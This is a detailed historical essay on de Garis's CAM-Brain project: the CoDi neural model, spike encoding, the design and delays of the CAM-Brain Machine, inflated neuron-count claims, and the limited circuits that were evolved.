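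In 1996 de Garis told Gers that he was losing faith in the old model and listed what he wanted from a new one, above all that it be simple enough to build directly in electronics. By de Garis's account, Gers went away for two weeks and came back with CoDi. The new model has the narrow trails and stored directions that Signorini had recommended, but de Garis credits the design to Gers. Gers and de Garis (1997) describe only two kinds of cell behaviour in CoDi, which give the model its name, short for "Collect and Distribute".

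Each cell is a cube with six neighbours, one for each face. It can be a neuron, part of an axon, part of a dendrite, or blank. At most one cell in every 2 × 2 × 3 block can be a neuron, so a module of 13,824 cells has room for 1,152 neurons.

At the start, a few cells are neurons and the rest are blank. Every cell holds a six-bit growth instruction, with one bit for each face. These instructions take up 82,944 of the chromosome's 91,008 bits. The other 8,064 bits equal seven for each place where a neuron can go. They presumably record where the neurons are, which way they face and which of their inputs are inhibitory.

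Each neuron then sends out growth signals continuously, alternating between "grow dendrite" through its future input faces and "grow axon" through its future output face. A blank cell that receives one of these signals becomes a dendrite or axon cell, depending on the signal. It stores the direction the signal came from and passes later growth signals through whichever faces its instruction allows.

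For example, suppose the six bits stand for north, east, south, west, up and down, and a signal is travelling north. A cell with the instruction 100000 continues the branch straight on, 010000 turns it east, 110000 splits it in two, and 000000 stops it. When growth has finished, each neuron has its own dendrite tree and axon tree.

A cell that already belongs to a tree does not respond to growth signals from any other direction, so a tree stops where it runs into another, and collisions need no special rules. Mutations also have more local effects than before. Changing one cell's instruction affects only a branch that passes through that cell and whatever grows beyond it, and has no effect if no branch reaches the cell.

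In the signalling phase, every signal is a single bit, so a cell either sends a spike or does not. An axon cell takes input only from the side it grew from and sends the same bit to its other five neighbours one tick later. A dendrite cell does the reverse, taking bits from five neighbours and sending one bit back towards its neuron. A spike from one neuron therefore spreads through its whole axon tree and enters any dendrite that touches the tree. A synapse in this model is just a place where an axon cell and a dendrite cell are next to each other.

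The neuron counts the spikes that reach it. It has an accumulator of four bits, enough to distinguish 16 values, and each incoming spike adds 1 or subtracts 1, depending on whether that input is excitatory or inhibitory. Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues (1999), in *CoDi Technique*, give a formal definition. In their simulations, the neuron fires when the total reaches 2, and the total then goes back to 0:

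| Tick | Excitatory spikes | Inhibitory spikes | Total | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |

The total does not fade between spikes. After the spike at tick 3, the next excitatory spike would have made the neuron fire whether it came one tick later or a hundred.

Each input counts as only +1 or −1, so the strength of a connection depends on the shape of the axon and dendrite trees. Suppose an axon touches another neuron's dendrites in two places, and the routes to that neuron are 5 and 8 cells long. A single spike then arrives twice, three ticks apart, which is enough to make the neuron fire. With only one point of contact, the neuron would need two spikes to fire.

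If the two routes are equally long and join inside the same dendrite, the result depends on how a dendrite cell combines its inputs, which the two ATR reports define differently. Buller and colleagues have the cell send a spike if at least one input has a spike (OR), so two simultaneous spikes merge into one. De Garis and colleagues use exclusive OR (XOR), in which an even number of spikes cancels out, so two simultaneous spikes produce nothing. The neuron also differs, with five inputs and one output in one report and four inputs and two outputs in the other. A circuit that evolved under one set of rules might well fail under the other.

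CoDi needs far less space per neuron than the old model. In 1995 de Garis had expected to fit about 40 neurons into a million cells, or one per 25,000 cells. CoDi allows one per 12. But a module with the full 1,152 neurons has an average of only 11 cells per neuron left for dendrites and axons, so most of its connections must be short.

The new density probably also explains why de Garis said in November 1996, "We already have 10 million neurons" (Broderick 1996, *de Garis brain project*). He also said he expected to reach a billion on time. In April his largest network, which he had printed as an eight-square-metre poster, had 100,000 neurons. The CAM-8 had room for 128 million cells, which at 12 cells per neuron is 10.7 million neurons. Gers and de Garis wrote more cautiously that the machine could grow a structure with "several million". Both figures measure how many neurons fitted into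 the memory. The machine would have needed 0.64 seconds to update them all once, so it could not have evolved them to do anything useful in a reasonable time.

### Reading numbers from single bits

In the old model, the state of a cell was the value of the signal. CoDi's signals were single bits, and one bit cannot specify the angle of a robot's joint, so the group had to decide what number a string of ones and zeros represented.

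De Garis and colleagues first considered counting the spikes in a fixed period. This is slow because each module must wait for the period to end before it has a result, and in a large brain a signal might pass through 20 or 30 modules in a row. They worried that their planned robot kitten might take many seconds to react to a finger waved in front of it. They also tried counting how many of a module's outputs fired on the same tick. This gave a result immediately, but it fluctuated too much.

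The method they chose, which Korkin, Nawa and de Garis (1998), in *A Spike Interval Information Coding Representation for ATR's CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)*, presented at a conference in Lausanne, replaces every spike with a short fixed curve and adds the curves together. The curve is called a filter. De Garis and colleagues explain it with a simplified filter of five numbers, (1, 4, 9, 5, −2), and the spike train 1101001, which has spikes at ticks 0, 1, 3 and 6:

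| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike at 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | | | | |
| Spike at 1 | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | | | |
| Spike at 3 | | | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | |
| Spike at 6 | | | | | | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 |
| Sum | 1 | 5 | 13 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 | −2 |

The bottom row is the signal. If s(t) is the bit at tick t and f₀ to f₄ are the filter's five numbers, the signal at tick t is f₀s(t) + f₁s(t−1) + f₂s(t−2) + f₃s(t−3) + f₄s(t−4). Mathematicians call this convolution. The signal depends on the spacing of the spikes as well as their number. Two spikes on consecutive ticks produce a peak of 14, while two spikes five ticks apart never take it above 9.

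A robot's sensors and motors require the opposite conversion, from a curve to spikes. The group's procedure for this, the Hough Spiker Algorithm, subtracts the filter from the curve wherever it fits. At each tick it compares the five numbers of the filter with the next five values of the curve. If none of the filter's numbers is larger than the value it is compared with, the algorithm writes a 1 and subtracts the filter. Otherwise it writes a 0 and leaves the curve alone. Then it moves on one tick. Starting from the bottom row of the last table, it goes as follows:

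| Tick | Next five values | Does the filter fit? | Bit | The five values afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 5, 13, 15, 7 | yes | 1 | 0, 1, 4, 10, 9 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 10, 9, 7 | yes | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 4, 9 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 4, 9, 6 | no | 0 | unchanged |
| 3 | 1, 4, 9, 6, 2 | yes | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 4 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1, 4, 9 | no | 0 | unchanged |
| 5 | 0, 1, 4, 9, 5 | no | 0 | unchanged |
| 6 | 1, 4, 9, 5, −2 | yes | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

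The bits are 1101001, the original spike train, and nothing remains of the curve.

The match is perfect because this curve came from spikes. For most curves, the algorithm can only find an approximation. When the group used their full filter to convert a smooth curve into spikes and back, the error was about 2 per cent. They found that the method works well if the values are large and do not change too quickly. Low values cause trouble. If a curve stays at 3, for example, the small filter never fits because its middle number is 9, so the algorithm writes only zeros, which convert back to 0 instead of 3. De Garis and colleagues suggested adding a constant to every signal before converting it.

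With the two conversions, a person could design a module by drawing the desired input and output curves. But the neurons inside the module still receive only single bits and count them, so evolution has to find a circuit whose spikes add up to the right curve. De Garis and colleagues acknowledge that evolving such a circuit is a separate problem from converting signals accurately.

### The price of one bit

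De Garis and colleagues call the restriction to one bit "rather severe". They accepted it because the model had to fit on the reprogrammable chips available at the time, and they thought the two conversions only partly compensated for it. They suggested that a later machine might use multi-bit signals to make its modules more evolvable.

In their defence, they correctly point out that nerve fibres in the brain also carry all-or-nothing spikes, but biological synapses differ in strength. So did the connections in de Garis's first model, where a signal could have any of 481 values and faded by an amount that evolution could adjust. In CoDi, a connection can become stronger only if the trees grow more points of contact and the spikes from these don't arrive in the same dendrite at the same moment. Moving a branch by one cell may therefore add or remove a whole spike, whereas in the old model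 a slightly longer dendrite made the signal slightly weaker. De Garis had hoped for circuits that evolution could improve in small steps, and the all-or-nothing spikes probably made the steps larger.

The group also committed to the chips before it had published a way to read the signals. ATR and Korkin signed the contract for a machine based on Xilinx's XC6264 chips on 24 December 1996, according to an update by de Garis that Leitl forwarded to a mailing list (*"CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)" Contract Signed!*, 1997). Korkin and colleagues presented the filter 21 months later. In December 1998 the algorithm for turning curves into spikes was still a recent discovery, and most of the circuits the group had evolved by then used plain ones and zeros for input and output.

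## 1997 to 2000: how the CAM-Brain Machine worked

Michael Korkin contacted de Garis in the second half of 1996, after reading his papers. Korkin had a doctorate in digital image processing from Moscow and designed hardware for a medical imaging firm in Denver. De Garis, who had the original idea for the project but was not an electronic engineer, sent him the details of CoDi, Gers's neural model, and asked whether he could build it from FPGAs. Korkin thought he could, de Garis's manager at ATR approved the money, and Korkin built the machine.

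The fullest description of the machine is the ATR report by de Garis and colleagues, which ATR issued in April 2000. They wrote it in December 1998, before Genobyte had delivered anything, so its figures are design specifications, not measurements. *Building Artificial Brains*, a student paper from March 1999 (McLennan, 1999), already lists the same text as a manuscript submitted to a journal. In November 1999, Buller and colleagues printed revised figures that Korkin had given them.

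### One cube from 72 chips

The core of the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM) is a single CoDi module built in hardware. The module is a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 cells, each with its own circuit, so all the cells can change state on the same clock tick.

The cube was too big for one chip. Xilinx's XC6264 has 16,384 small logic cells, each of which can compute a simple logical function and store one bit. A CoDi cell needs about 85 of them, so a chip has room for a block of 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 CoDi cells. Filling the cube takes 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 of these blocks, with one chip for each. A block has 208 outer cell faces, and its chip needs a connection for each face to exchange signals with neighbouring chips.

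Each chip sits on its own small circuit board with 16 megabytes of memory, and the 72 boards plug into one large board with more than 30,000 connections. If a chip gets too hot, a sensor stops the clock. De Garis and colleagues say the machine has 7.2 million logic gates, which assumes 100,000 gates per chip. Xilinx's *XC6200 Field Programmable Gate Arrays* gives a range of 64,000 to 100,000 gates per chip, so the total could be as low as 4.6 million.

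Opposite faces of the cube are joined, so a nerve fibre that grows out of the east face comes back in through the west face. De Garis and colleagues say this effectively doubles each dimension. It stops branches from ending at the edges but adds no cells for them to grow in.

In the 1998 design, a module could take signals from 180 others, through 60 points on each of its three pairs of faces. The 1999 version had 64 points per pair, or 192 in total, with 188 for inputs and 4 for outputs. De Garis and Korkin say they usually used only one output because this made modules easier to evolve.

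Thompson's chromosome had set the wiring of the chip itself. On the CBM, every CoDi cell is the same fixed circuit, and the chromosome only supplies the bits in the cell's registers, which control how the cell behaves. Evolution can therefore produce new arrangements of CoDi's neurons, axons and dendrites, but not new kinds of logic circuit.

The fastest clock setting in the 1998 design was 11 MHz, or 11 million ticks a second, which gives the machine's best-known figure:

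13,824 cells × 11 million ticks per second ≈ 152 billion cell updates per second

At its slowest clock setting, 8.25 MHz, the CAM-Brain Machine updated 114 billion cells per second. That was 570 times the speed of the CAM-8, more than the 500 times the group had asked for. By November 1999 the fastest setting was 9.47 MHz, which gives the 131 billion updates per second (usually rounded to 130 billion) in later publications.

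They also compared the machine to 10,000 personal computers. At 131 billion updates a second, that works out to about 13 million per PC, which is believable for a 500 MHz processor running a straightforward simulation of CoDi. The comparison applies only to this kind of program, because a PC can also do many things the CBM can't.

### Evolving a module

To evolve a module, the machine first stores a population of chromosomes, usually 30 to 100, in the memory beside the chips. Each chromosome has 91,008 bits, or 1,264 for each chip. A chip can load its share in about 2.4 microseconds at the memory's stated speed of 66 megabytes a second. It can do this while the previous circuit is still running.

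The circuit then grows for a few hundred ticks. De Garis and Korkin describe a slightly different version of CoDi's neuron from the two in the earlier ATR reports. For each of the 1,152 possible places, one bit of the chromosome determines whether there is a neuron. The neuron's six growth bits determine whether each face grows an axon or a dendrite, and six more bits determine whether a signal arriving at each face adds or subtracts. The whole chromosome consists of every cell's growth instruction plus seven bits for each possible place, one for the neuron's presence and six for whether arriving signals add or subtract.

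When growth has finished, the machine sends spike trains into the module for up to about 1,000 ticks. A separate unit collects the output spikes, converts them into a curve with the group's filter, and compares this with the user's target curve. At each tick it adds the absolute difference between the two to a running total, so the total error is ready as soon as the test ends. If the module produces 1, 5, 13, 15, 7 and the target is 0, 5, 10, 15, 10, the total error is 1 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 3 = 7.

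Some modules need several tests. A pattern-detecting module, for example, has to respond to its target pattern and ignore others. The machine can run such tests one after another on the same circuit, clearing all signals between them, and add up the scores. De Garis and colleagues recommend presenting the wanted and unwanted patterns for about the same total time, because if the correct response is silence for most of the test, evolution may favour modules that are mostly silent.

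An ordinary PC connected to the machine then picks the best chromosomes. The CBM itself breeds from them, using every cell at once. Each cell holds its part of both parents and two strings called masks, one for crossover and one for mutation. With six bits, this could work as follows:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| First parent | 110100 |
| Second parent | 011001 |
| Crossover mask (1 = copy the first parent, 0 = copy the second) | 111000 |
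| Child before mutation | 110001 |
| Mutation mask (1 = flip this bit) | 000010 |
| Finished child | 110011 |

Making a child takes nanoseconds because the machine processes all the cells in parallel. The cycle then repeats with the new population, for 200 to 600 generations.

Building the scoring into the hardware made it fast, but sacrificed one of the main attractions of genetic algorithms, which is that they can work from a score for the overall result. De Garis had evolved his stick legs by scoring only how far they walked. The CBM's scoring unit required a target curve, so somebody had to know the right output at every tick.

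This was a problem for the robot kitten that the brain was supposed to control. De Garis and colleagues wrote that testing each circuit on a real robot would be "hopelessly slow", so they planned to evolve the kitten's movements in commercial simulation software on ordinary computers. De Garis and Korkin add that the resulting curves would then serve as targets for the CBM. For movement, then, the CBM would only have copied what slower computers had already found. The group admitted that this went against the project's purpose, but expected movement to need only a small share of the modules.

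### One second or several?

The group's publications usually say that the CBM evolves a module in about a second, and the subtitle of the ATR report says "in a Second". The same report says that a full evolution run takes 829 billion cell updates, the figure behind the CAM-8's 69 minutes. At the CBM's highest design speed, this takes

829 billion ÷ 152 billion per second ≈ 5.5 seconds

and at the 131 billion of 1999 it takes 6.3 seconds.

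The one-second figure probably comes from a shorter run than the full one in the ATR report, which tests 60,000 circuits. When de Garis first described the machine in 1996, in the note that Leitl forwarded, he assumed a population of 100 and about 100 generations, or 10,000 circuits. At 1,000 ticks per circuit, that is 10 million ticks, which take 0.9 seconds at 11 MHz.

The real machine was slower than the calculation above suggests. *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (De Garis, De Penning and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results from the hardware and gave the time for a run of 100 generations with a population of 100 as "a few seconds". If "a few" means three, the full run of 60,000 circuits would take about 18 seconds. The calculation leaves out the ticks needed for growth and the time the PC needs to choose parents, which may explain some of the difference. The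 claim changed accordingly, and the subtitle of *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (De Garis and Korkin, 2002) includes the phrase "in seconds".

Whether the machine took one second or 18 to evolve a module would make little difference to the time needed to build a brain, because the engineers' work would take much longer. De Garis and colleagues assumed that an engineer would need half an hour to decide what a module should do, write its test and specify its connections. For 32,768 modules that is about 16,400 hours, or two years' work for four people. Evolving every module once would take the machine 9 hours at one second each, or a week at 18 seconds each. The two-year estimate holds only if nearly every module evolves successfully with little rethinking by the engineer. De Garis and Korkin later allowed 16 people for about 64,000 modules, twice as many people per module, but still counted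 half an hour for each module.

### Thousands of modules in one cube

The machine has one cube, so it can run only one module at a time. To run a brain, it stores the finished modules in memory and loads them into the cube in turn. While one module runs, the cells load the next one into a second set of registers, so the cube doesn't have to stop between modules.

Each module runs for 96 ticks before the next takes over, and the machine saves its output spikes in memory as 96-bit strings. Before a module that receives those signals runs, the machine looks up its sources in a list, fetches their saved strings and feeds them in. The connections between modules are therefore entries in this list instead of wires. In an example from de Garis and Korkin, one entry links output 2 of module 3102 to input 134 of module 63195. A user could draw the connections with standard circuit-diagram software,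 and the CBM's own software would turn the drawing into the list.

In the 1998 design there was room for 32,768 modules. Each has up to 1,152 neurons, so the whole brain has

32,768 × 1,152 = 37,748,736 places for neurons

At any moment, however, no more than 1,152 of these neurons are running. The rest are data in memory, waiting for their turn.

The 1999 specification raised the number of modules to 64,640, for a total of 74,465,280 neurons. The machine still had 72 chips and 1.18 gigabytes of memory, so the memory available for each cell of each stored module fell from about 21 bits to about 10.5. Korkin had presumably found a more compact way to store a module. The cube was no faster, and nearly twice as many modules shared it, so each one ran about half as often.

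### Fast enough for a robot?

The group's target for robot control was 50 to 100 ticks per module, 10 to 20 times a second. De Garis and colleagues say that in a full brain of 32,768 modules, each cell gets about 288 ticks a second. This matches the middle clock setting, 9.42 MHz:

9.42 million ÷ 32,768 ≈ 288 ticks per second

288 ÷ 96 = 3 turns per second

Each turn was long enough, but each module got only three turns a second instead of 10 to 20. By the group's own standard, a full brain was too slow to control a robot, although according to the same report the machine's speed "should enable real time control".

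The shortage of turns also delays any signal that has to pass through a series of modules. De Garis and colleagues expected chains of 20 modules or more, and the delay depends on the order in which the machine runs them. If each module runs just before the one that supplies its input, it has to wait until the next round for the signal, so 20 modules take 20 rounds, or 6.7 seconds. If each module runs after its supplier, the signal can pass through all 20 in one round, which takes a third of a second. In a random order, the wait averages half a round per connection, or a little over three seconds for the chain.

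The table compares three sizes of brain at 9.42 MHz:

| Modules | Ticks per second for each module | Turns per second | Delay through 20 modules, worst order | Delay, best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 942 | 9.8 | 2.0 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 32,768 | 288 | 3.0 | 6.7 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 64,640 | 146 | 1.5 | 13.2 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

De Garis and colleagues do not say how the machine would order the modules. A sensible order would remove most of the delay in a simple chain, but not in a loop, where the last module feeds back into the first, because at least one module in the loop must run before the module that supplies its input. This is a serious limitation for a robot that has to react to the results of its own movements. A badly ordered full brain would also have reacted slowly, the same problem that had led the group to reject counting spikes.

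With 10,000 modules, the CBM very nearly meets the lower limit of 10 turns a second. The group was planning a brain of this size when it ordered the machine, and de Garis was still reporting it as the goal in 1998. The larger brains in the publicity needed a faster machine.

Some of the publicity also confused how often each cell updates with how often the machine goes through all the modules. Bioprocess Online's *Robotic Brains Brewing At Academic, R&D Labs* (1999) says the machine would go through all 32,768 modules 300 times a second, which is about a hundred times too many. A biography of de Garis from the Krasnow Institute, a research institute at George Mason University, says more accurately that the machine could update the brain 300 times a second, since each cell changes about that often.

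### From a billion neurons to 75 million

De Garis gave several figures for the size of the brain over the years. They did not all count the same thing:

| When | Public figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| From 1993 | 1 billion | Neurons planned for 2001 |
| 1996 to 1997 | 10 million | Neurons already grown, probably in the CAM-8's memory |
| 1998 to 1999 | 40 million | Places for neurons in 32,768 modules (37.7 million) |
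| From late 1999 | 75 million | Places for neurons in 64,640 modules (74.5 million) |
| 2001 | "nearly 100 million" | The same 74.5 million places |

The figure of 10 million is the most misleading, because de Garis said in a 1997 talk abstract, *ATR's BILLION NEURON ARTIFICIAL BRAIN PROJECT*, that the group had "already created neural circuits containing 10 million neurons". Korkin was still building the CBM at the time, so these neurons can't have been in it.

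*The latest on de Garis's CAM brains* (Broderick, 1997) reproduces de Garis's home page from that December, on which he still promised a billion neurons by 2001. The page also describes the group's plan to build a brain of 10,000 modules with roughly 100 neurons each. That is about one million neurons, a tenth of the number de Garis said the group already had. He forecast growth to a million modules in 2001 to 2002 and 10 million in 2003 to 2005. At 100 neurons per module, the brain would not reach a billion neurons until the last of these stages.

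The same page says the modules would go into a memory of "trillions" of cells, all of which the machine would update often enough for real-time use, "e.g. 2500 times a second". At 100 billion cell updates a second, the machine could update only 40 million cells that often. Updating one trillion cells once would take it ten seconds.

The later figures come from the machine's design and are easier to check, but they are upper limits, which assume that the memory is full and that every module has a neuron in every possible place. De Garis and colleagues describe a typical module as having several hundred neurons. If the average were 500, a full set of 64,640 modules would have about 32 million. None of the figures from 1998 onwards is a count of neurons in a brain that anyone had built.

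In *The Artilect War*, de Garis first writes that his work deals with nearly 100 million neurons, and later that the actual number is 75 million, "only one order of magnitude off" his target. The machine could hold about a thirteenth of the billion neurons he had promised. Even that would have sounded unlikely in 1993. But he had promised a working brain, and in 2001 he acknowledged that he still had to design one, which would take several years.

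### Discontinued chips

The December 1996 contract called for a prototype by April 1997 and a complete machine by the end of the year. In June 1997 de Garis announced by email that he and Korkin were about to show the prototype at a conference. Leitl (1997) forwarded the email to a mailing list in *MAXIMIZING EVOLUTION SPEED & CAM-BRAIN MACHINE*. De Garis expected further machines to cost about $70,000 each and to go on sale in 1998. By December 1997 he expected the full machine in the summer of 1998, and by December 1998 he expected it in the first quarter of 1999.

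According to de Garis, the main problem was that Xilinx stopped making the chips. Korkin had to fight the company for the remaining stock, which took him many months. The chips he got were untested, and he had to test them himself without the thorough software Xilinx would have used. He had a small budget, one full-time assistant and a few part-timers.

Xilinx moved on to a much larger chip, the Virtex, but de Garis and Korkin complained that users could not reconfigure it in pieces as small as the XC6200 chips allowed. Genobyte had a licence from ATR and Japan's Key Technologies Center to sell CBMs to other customers, but it could not go on building the same machine for long, because each one needed 72 XC6264 chips and nobody was making them any more.

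Genobyte delivered the first machine to ATR in the first half of 1999, but it still had faults. De Garis and Korkin say it was first used in research in December 1999. But in *The Artilect War*, de Garis says the machines were not working well enough for real evolution experiments until the middle of 2000. By then he had left ATR, and the first machine had stayed there.

The hardware difficulties may also explain why the top clock speed fell from 11 to 9.47 MHz between the two specifications, while the stated power consumption rose from 1 to 1.5 kilowatts. In 2001 de Garis put the price at $500,000, about seven times his 1997 estimate. The CBM was still good value for this one purpose, since it was about 650 times as fast as the CAM-8, which had cost $40,000, for 12.5 times the price. By early 2001 there were four CBMs, two of them in Belgium.

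## 1998 to 2003: what the evolved circuits could do

Most of the evolved circuits that de Garis's group described in detail never ran on the CAM-Brain Machine. The six in the ATR report came from software simulations that the group ran while Korkin was still building the hardware. McLennan credited the machine with these circuits in March 1999, nine months before anyone used it for research.

The simulations tested what de Garis calls evolvability, meaning how easily a genetic algorithm can find a circuit of a given kind that does a given job. CoDi's evolvability was in doubt because its signals were single bits.

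### Exclusive OR and timers

The group began with exclusive OR, because failure at something so simple would have cast doubt on the whole approach. The module has two inputs, A and B, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each of the four combinations ran for 64 ticks with steady inputs, and every correct output bit earned a point, for a maximum of 256. With a population of only 15, the best module scored 240 after about 20 generations:

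| A | B | Output wanted | Output of the best module | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | all 0s | 0s, except for a stray 1 on the eighth tick | 63 |
| 1 | 0 | all 1s | seven 0s, then 1s | 57 |
| 0 | 1 | all 1s | eight 0s, then 1s | 56 |
| 0 | 0 | all 0s | all 0s | 64 |

Signals take several ticks to cross the module, so no circuit could score 256. From the ninth tick on, every bit is right. But the task was easier than it sounds, because a dendrite cell in this version of CoDi already combines its inputs by exclusive OR. Evolution may have had to do little more than lead both signals into one dendrite. The stray 1 is what one would expect if A's signal arrived a tick before B's.

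The timer was harder. Its inputs fired constantly, and it had to output 30 zeros, then 20 ones, then 20 zeros, so the changes had to come from activity inside the circuit. The group used a smaller space of about 4,000 cells with some 150 neurons, and a population of 24. A perfect module appeared after about 150 generations, or 3,600 tests. A few days later the group raised the neuron density to about 90 per cent of the maximum and got a perfect module after about 50 generations.

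They then tried a longer target of 30 zeros, 20 ones, 24 zeros, 16 ones and 20 zeros. Each correct bit earned 12 points in the first stretch and 7, 3, 2 and 1 in the later ones, so that evolution would favor getting the early part right first. After about 100 generations with a population of 30, the best module scored 0.957 of the maximum. It got 104 of the 110 bits right, and all its errors came from switching late, by three ticks the first time and one tick each of the other three times.

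These scores look higher than they are, because the targets contain a lot of zeros. A module that never fires at all would get more than half the points on both timers:

| Module | Best score | Maximum | Score of a module that never fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive OR | 240 | 256 | 128 |
| Timer | 130 | 130 | 70 |
| Multiple timer | 597 | 624 | 452 |

Still, the evolved modules did much better than silence, and the speed of the search surprised the group. The standard chromosome has about 90,000 bits, some 300 times the length at which Whitley expected trouble with layered networks. De Garis and colleagues suggest that so many different circuits can do the job that evolution soon finds one. This is plausible, especially because many of the bits have no effect (a growth instruction matters only if a branch reaches its cell). If so, the quick results may be due more to the tasks than to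 CoDi. Each timer got the same input in every test, so evolution only had to find a circuit that produces one particular string.

### Responding to one input and not another

The group scored the other three modules by comparing the number of ones in two runs, rather than specifying the output bit by bit. Each circuit ran for 90 ticks with one input and, after a reset, for another 90 with a different input. If the first run produced more ones, the score was 10,000 times the difference. If the second run produced more, the circuit still scored 100 times the difference, because it had responded differently to the two inputs. A tiny bonus for every spike favoured circuits that fired over those that stayed silent.

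| Module | Input that should give many ones | Input that should give few | Extra ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | steady signal, switch off | steady signal, switch on | 42 |
| Square-wave detector | 111000, repeated | 1111100000, repeated | 48 |
| Line-motion detector | a line moving down a grid | random points on the grid | 35 |

The switch, a kind of part a brain needs to turn behaviours on and off, is the clearest success. The module fired 51 times with the switch off, eventually on every tick, and nine times with it on, once every six ticks.

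The square-wave test was well designed in that it requires a circuit to react to the timing of spikes. Both waves are half ones and half zeros, so a circuit can't tell them apart just by counting spikes over a long period. But the group reports no tests with other waves, and a module that responds to 111000 and not to 1111100000 might respond just as strongly to 1100 or to a steady signal.

The line detector, for which the group made larger claims, has the same weakness. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had won a Nobel Prize for work on the cat's visual system, where they found cells that fire strongly when a line at a particular angle moves at a particular speed. In the simulation, the input was a grid of 12 by 12 points. To represent a moving line, one row fired on each tick, from top to bottom, repeatedly. The comparison input was noise, with 12 randomly chosen points firing on each tick.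 After several hundred generations, the five best circuits produced between 29 and 35 more ones for the line than for the noise.

De Garis and colleagues call this "quite an achievement". Both inputs contain 12 spikes per tick, so the module responded to the pattern and not to the amount of light. But they compared the moving line only with noise, not with a line moving up, a vertical line, a line at another speed or a stationary line. Every point on the grid also fires exactly once every 12 ticks as the line moves, so a circuit could have passed by detecting this rhythm instead of motion.

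Nobody knew which of these things the circuit was doing. The group admits this, and describes evolution as giving "superior engineering, but inferior science". The claim about science is fair, but the group offers no evidence for the claim about engineering, because it did not compare any module with one an engineer had designed for the same job. An engineer can make an exclusive OR from a few logic gates and a timer from a counter.

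They also don't say how many attempts failed. They present the six modules as a sample and remark at the end of the report that "not all neural net modules evolve as one would wish". The sample shows that CoDi could do these things, but without a failure rate it doesn't show how often a brain builder could expect to get a working module.

### Following a curve

The CAM-Brain Machine scored modules on smooth curves rather than raw bits, and the group reported less about such modules. In simulation, one module evolved to produce three periods of a sine wave. Another, the "halver", took a constant input and output half its value. In the group's examples, it turned 600 into roughly 300 and 400 into roughly 200.

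An irregular curve was harder. De Garis and Korkin set a random target and found that the best module followed it fairly well, but only for a limited time. They call this limit the module's "evolvable capacity". Their remedy was to cut a long curve into slices and evolve a separate module for each.

This would use up modules quickly. In a full brain of 64,640 modules, each module gets about 146 ticks a second. A module that could follow its target for 300 ticks would control one motor for about two seconds, and then something would have to switch to the next module at the right moment. De Garis and Korkin do not say how long their module followed its target.

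### A memory unit from home computers

The best-tested module came from Andrzej Buller, a Polish researcher who worked at ATR and in Gdansk. He and his colleagues got some of their results from anonymous volunteers in Gdansk, who ran hundreds of simulated evolutions on their home PCs.

One of these circuits converts frequency into delay. The more slowly the input spikes arrive, the longer the module waits before it starts firing. It matched 97.4 per cent of the target bits, but only on the examples that had guided its evolution. The other circuit is a memory unit with two inputs. It should start firing after four spikes in a row on the first input and continue until four in a row arrive on the second. Buller and colleagues tested it on 32 examples that had not been used in its evolution, and it got every bit right.

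So this module had learned something more general than a list of correct answers. It also held a state after its input had stopped, which none of the earlier modules had needed to do. But it was less exact than its score suggests. Three spikes also switched it on or off, and two nearly always did, so the 32 examples can't have included a test of whether it ignores bursts shorter than four. Buller and colleagues treat this as an interesting property. In a brain full of imperfect signals, it could help, because a damaged message would still get through, or do harm, because two stray spikes could change the memory.

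De Garis and colleagues had already speculated that spikes circulating in a loop could act as a memory, and that CoDi modules might therefore learn. They sketched a test based on Pavlov's dogs, with one input for meat and one for a bell. The module should respond to meat alone and ignore the bell alone, but respond to the bell alone if it had just received both together. They did not report a module that could do this.

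Buller and colleagues acknowledge how little CoDi can do so far. They imagine a critic objecting that ordinary neural networks already read handwriting and drive cars, while CoDi can convert frequency into delay or "serve as a kind of flip-flop only" (a one-bit memory). They answer that people could have mocked the Wright brothers' aeroplane in the same way by comparing it with a train. They argue that CoDi systems can grow almost without limit through the addition of modules, and that whole brains could evolve over generations because every module has a chromosome.

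The Wright brothers' critics could see their aeroplane fly. The equivalent for CoDi would have been a small working brain, and nobody had connected enough modules to find out whether larger systems would work.

### On the machine itself

The hardware could not score these circuits as the simulator had, because its scoring unit only compared the output with a target curve. The simulator had scored the switch and the two detectors on how much their two outputs differed, and had given more weight to the multiple timer's early bits. On the machine, a detector would have to reach a chosen level for each pattern, which is stricter than firing more for one than for the other. Success in the simulator therefore did not guarantee success on the machine.

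*Simulating the Evolution of 2D Pattern Recognition on the CAM-Brain Machine*, a conference paper by de Garis, Korkin and colleagues (2000), still reported simulated work. De Garis, then at Starlab, wrote in early 2001 that a small team had recently started using the hardware, mainly for pattern recognition. The hardware could evolve a module that detected whether a line was moving up or down. This is a better test than the earlier one because both inputs are moving lines that differ only in direction. De Garis gives no score for the module and does not say whether it worked on lines at other speeds or angles.

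De Garis says that modules did not always evolve as the team wanted, "or even at all sometimes". He calls the work "a black art" and says that the engineers had no theory of how to make a module more evolvable. If a module failed, they could change how they scored it and run it again. If too many failed, he thought they might have to replace CoDi with another neural model.

The machine's speed helped with this, because a failed run took seconds instead of hours. But an engineer couldn't tell from the failure alone whether the target was badly chosen, the run was too short, or no CoDi circuit could do the job. De Garis allowed an engineer half an hour for each module, which left little time to find out.

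### Robokoneko

The brain was meant to control a robot kitten called Robokoneko, from the Japanese words for robot, child and cat. De Garis and colleagues said they chose a kitten to attract media attention, which they hoped would bring funding after 2001. They also wanted a demonstration that people without a PhD could judge, by seeing whether the robot behaved like a kitten.

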